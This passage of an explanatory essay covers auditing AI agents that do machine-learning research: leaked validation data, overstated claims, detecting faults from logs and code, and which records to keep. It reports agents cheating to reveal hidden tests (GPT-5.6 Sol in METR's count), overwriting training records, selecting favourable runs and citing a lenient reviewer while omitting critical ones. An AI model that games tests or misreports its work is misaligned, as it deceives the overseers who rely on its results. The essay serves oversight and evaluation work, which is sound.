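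The gain was only four rows. If the eight copies came from eight different validation rows, and training on them made the model get all eight right, the leak would add about 8 × 0.28 ≈ 2.3 right answers, because the baseline was wrong on 28 percent of rows. The leak could plausibly explain half or all of the gain.

The gain would have been weak evidence even without the leak. If the baseline and candidate 3 were equally good and differed on only those four rows, one of them would come out ahead on all four by chance one time in eight. If they differed on more rows, a lead of four would be even weaker evidence.

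A search for exact duplicates would have missed these copies because they were altered. Once the auditor has identified them, the obvious test is to remove them and retrain. The task allowed six model evaluations and Codex had used four, so two remained for this test. The published case records no such run, so it remains unclear whether the other 72 samples helped.

### Comparing the claim with the evidence

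A correct, traceable score can still fail to support the conclusion drawn from it. In another of the five tasks, Codex compared two optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. The model trained with the standard optimiser got 205 of 240 validation rows right, and the one trained with the alternative got 215. Without the review system, Codex recommended the alternative as the better optimiser, although it had run the standard one once and tried 167 settings of the alternative. With the review system, Codex still tried only one setting of the standard optimiser against 99 of the alternative, but it disclosed the imbalance and reported that it couldn't attribute the gain to the optimiser alone. A user who only wants the more accurate model can still use the one trained with the alternative, after allowing for selection bias in its score.

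Judging a claim is harder when the question is open-ended. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

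The lower-scoring paper was about models that make predictions from tables, and how to detect that new data differ from the data such a model was built for. The agent tried six statistics based on the model's internal workings, found no advantage, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The failures are evidence only about the six statistics the agent tried, and a different one might work.

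Kirgis and colleagues also read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. The agents started with ambitious claims, dropped them when the results were negative, and supplied a script to reproduce every result. Both papers would probably have passed an audit limited to reruns and logs.

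Epoch AI found almost the reverse, with the misleading part missing from the reports but visible in the logs. One possible reason is that Epoch AI's agents had a number to beat, while these agents could write a paper about a negative result. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

Another instance of the model reviewed each of the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It warned them that their conclusions were weak, objecting that six hand-designed statistics could not establish a general negative. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. An outside AI reviewer recommended acceptance of early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. An auditor should therefore count omitted reviews as well as omitted runs.

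Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done as well as the automated reviewer.

### What a reader can find in the paper alone

Luo and colleagues tested how much logs and code help an auditor. For each of four faults, they built a set of 200 research projects from the two AI systems they had studied, half with the fault and half without. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each project had the fault, given either the finished paper alone or the paper with the run logs and code.

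| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Choosing results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

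A reader of the paper does little better than guessing, which would give 50 percent, because a sentence such as "we trained on 80 percent of the data and tested on the rest" reads the same whether or not the code did that. Selection is even harder to detect from a paper because the discarded results aren't in it.

The way Luo and colleagues made the examples probably also contributed to the accuracy near 50 percent. Leakage was rare or absent in the real projects, so they inserted it by changing the code to put test data in the training set and editing the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers. If the papers stayed the same, nobody could have found the inserted leaks by reading them, and an accuracy near 50 percent was guaranteed. A real leak might at least produce a suspiciously high score. The 80 percent may be too high, because a leak inserted on purpose can be easier to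 find than one buried in a long script.

Luo and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four improvements, but with 200 projects in each setting, the accuracies in the table support a value that low only for leakage. For the choice of datasets, the same test gives about 0.002, which is still good evidence. The prompt printed for the last fault ends with a question about data leakage instead, which could have lowered accuracy if the team used that wording. The table doesn't separate the effect of the logs from that of the code.

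Varga's study of the gesture-recognition paper seems to contradict the result for papers alone. Varga gave the published PDF to six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and asked each whether the procedure was free from data leakage. All six answered no, and their main reason was that the same people were in both the training and test data.

The difference is most likely due to this paper containing the evidence. It gave the number of people, the split, and learning curves in which training and test accuracy were nearly identical. Luo and colleagues measured a 47 percent chance of spotting a leak from the paper alone. At that rate, six models judging independently would all succeed about 1 percent of the time. Varga's models were also newer, and their training data may have included earlier criticism of the 2021 paper, although Varga gave them none.

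Varga's study is good evidence that language models can recognise a leak when a paper describes the split, but it can't measure how often they would wrongly accuse a sound paper, because it didn't include one. A model that answers "leakage" every time would have passed. The prompt also directed the models to the learning curves and the table of errors, and some models treated ordinary signs of success as faults. Kimi 2.5, for example, listed the close match between training and test accuracy as a potential source of leakage, but an easy task can produce the same match.

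When most projects are sound, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects have a leak, and a journal runs the detector on their logs and code. It finds 83 of the leaks but also flags 22 percent of the 900 sound projects, which is 198. About 30 percent of the 281 alarms are real, and if an expert needs two hours per alarm, the false ones take about 400 hours to check. Rejecting flagged papers automatically would be worse, because more than two thirds of them would have no leak. The detector is still useful for deciding what to check first, since only about 2 percent of the projects it doesn't flag have a leak.

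Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every AI-generated paper and actively audit them. Their evidence supports this despite the flaws in the paper-only comparison, because auditors can't find faults in records they don't have. They also warn that people have hidden messages in papers to influence AI reviewers. An agent could do the same in its code comments or logs, but the experiment didn't test this.

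### Finding the important decision in a long log

An auditor who has the logs may still not understand them. Sun and colleagues tested eight language models on AgentMonBench, a set of 300 software-engineering examples in three equal parts. In the first part, the team changed five behaviours of a program in ways that its tests didn't detect, such as replacing an exact-match score with a looser measure of similarity. In the second, the models had to find undocumented behaviour in the code. In the third, they had to read logs of real conversations with coding agents and find the decision that the user later objected to.

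The review system collects related pieces of code or log entries, links each to its source and presents them together. All eight models located the evidence better in all three parts when they used the system. Their understanding improved less consistently. The best model, Kimi K3, scored 0.73 out of 1 for explaining the changed behaviours, compared with 0.69 without the system.

The team examined the failures of three models. The relevant lines had been in the model's input in 69 to 81 percent of failures in the two parts based on code, and in every failure in the part based on conversations. Better search tools therefore can't fix most of these errors.

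False alarms remained common in the conversations, even with the review system. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94 percent of the cases that needed the user's attention, but also 84 percent of those that didn't, so its users would soon learn to ignore the alarms. GLM-5.3 flagged only 16 percent of the cases that didn't need attention, but also only 54 percent of those that did.

The five Codex tasks are weaker evidence than the benchmark because the team ran each task only once with the system and once without it, and chose problems that were already known. The system also includes checklists that direct Codex to examine data separation and the fairness of comparisons. Codex might have found the altered validation records with a checklist alone, which would take far fewer resources to try.

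MLE-bench includes two optional tools for reviewing runs. A rule-violation detector uses a language model to look for breaches of the benchmark's rules. Its accuracy depends on the records it receives, and many teams on the leaderboard haven't published theirs. A plagiarism detector compares an agent's code with public Kaggle notebooks. A close match may mean that the agent copied a solution, remembered one from training or used standard boilerplate. The comparison can also miss a method that the agent has rewritten in different code. For example, a person had to recognise the six design choices that Cobra Agent shared with a winning solution.

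### Counting runs that broke the rules

When an audit finds cheating, evaluators must decide what to do with the score. METR (2026) faced this decision when measuring how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The model had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR warns that the result depends heavily on how evaluators detect and treat such attempts.

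As with leaked benchmark questions, the evaluator can count tasks on which the agent cheated as failures or leave them out. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks but cheated on 15 of those 60, its success rate is 45 percent by the first method and 53 percent by the second. Leaving them out is doubtful if the agent cheated because those tasks were hard. The report should include the number of tasks the agent passed legitimately, passed by cheating and failed, so readers can calculate the rate they need.

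### Records to keep

Most of these checks are impossible if nobody saved the right records during the run.

| Check | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Rerun the code | Final script, package versions, seeds, original data |
| Trace the numbers | Output of every run, with the script version and a fingerprint of each data file |
| Count the runs | Start time, settings and result of every run, including crashes |
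| Check the data | Row identifiers for the training, validation and test sets, and the source of any added data |
| Judge the claim | Instructions, original plan, drafts and all reviews |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a file's contents. It changes when the file changes, so the auditor can see that two runs used different data without keeping a copy of the data from each. The agent's stated reasoning is worth saving too. It contained the remark about fishing for checkpoints, though it isn't a reliable account of why the agent did something.

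The program that runs the agent should write these records to a place the agent can't change. An agent that keeps its own log can omit or delete a failed run, and the agent in DeltaML-Bench overwrote its training records. The program should also save each script before running it, because an agent often edits the same file dozens of times, and the final version may not be the one that produced the reported score.
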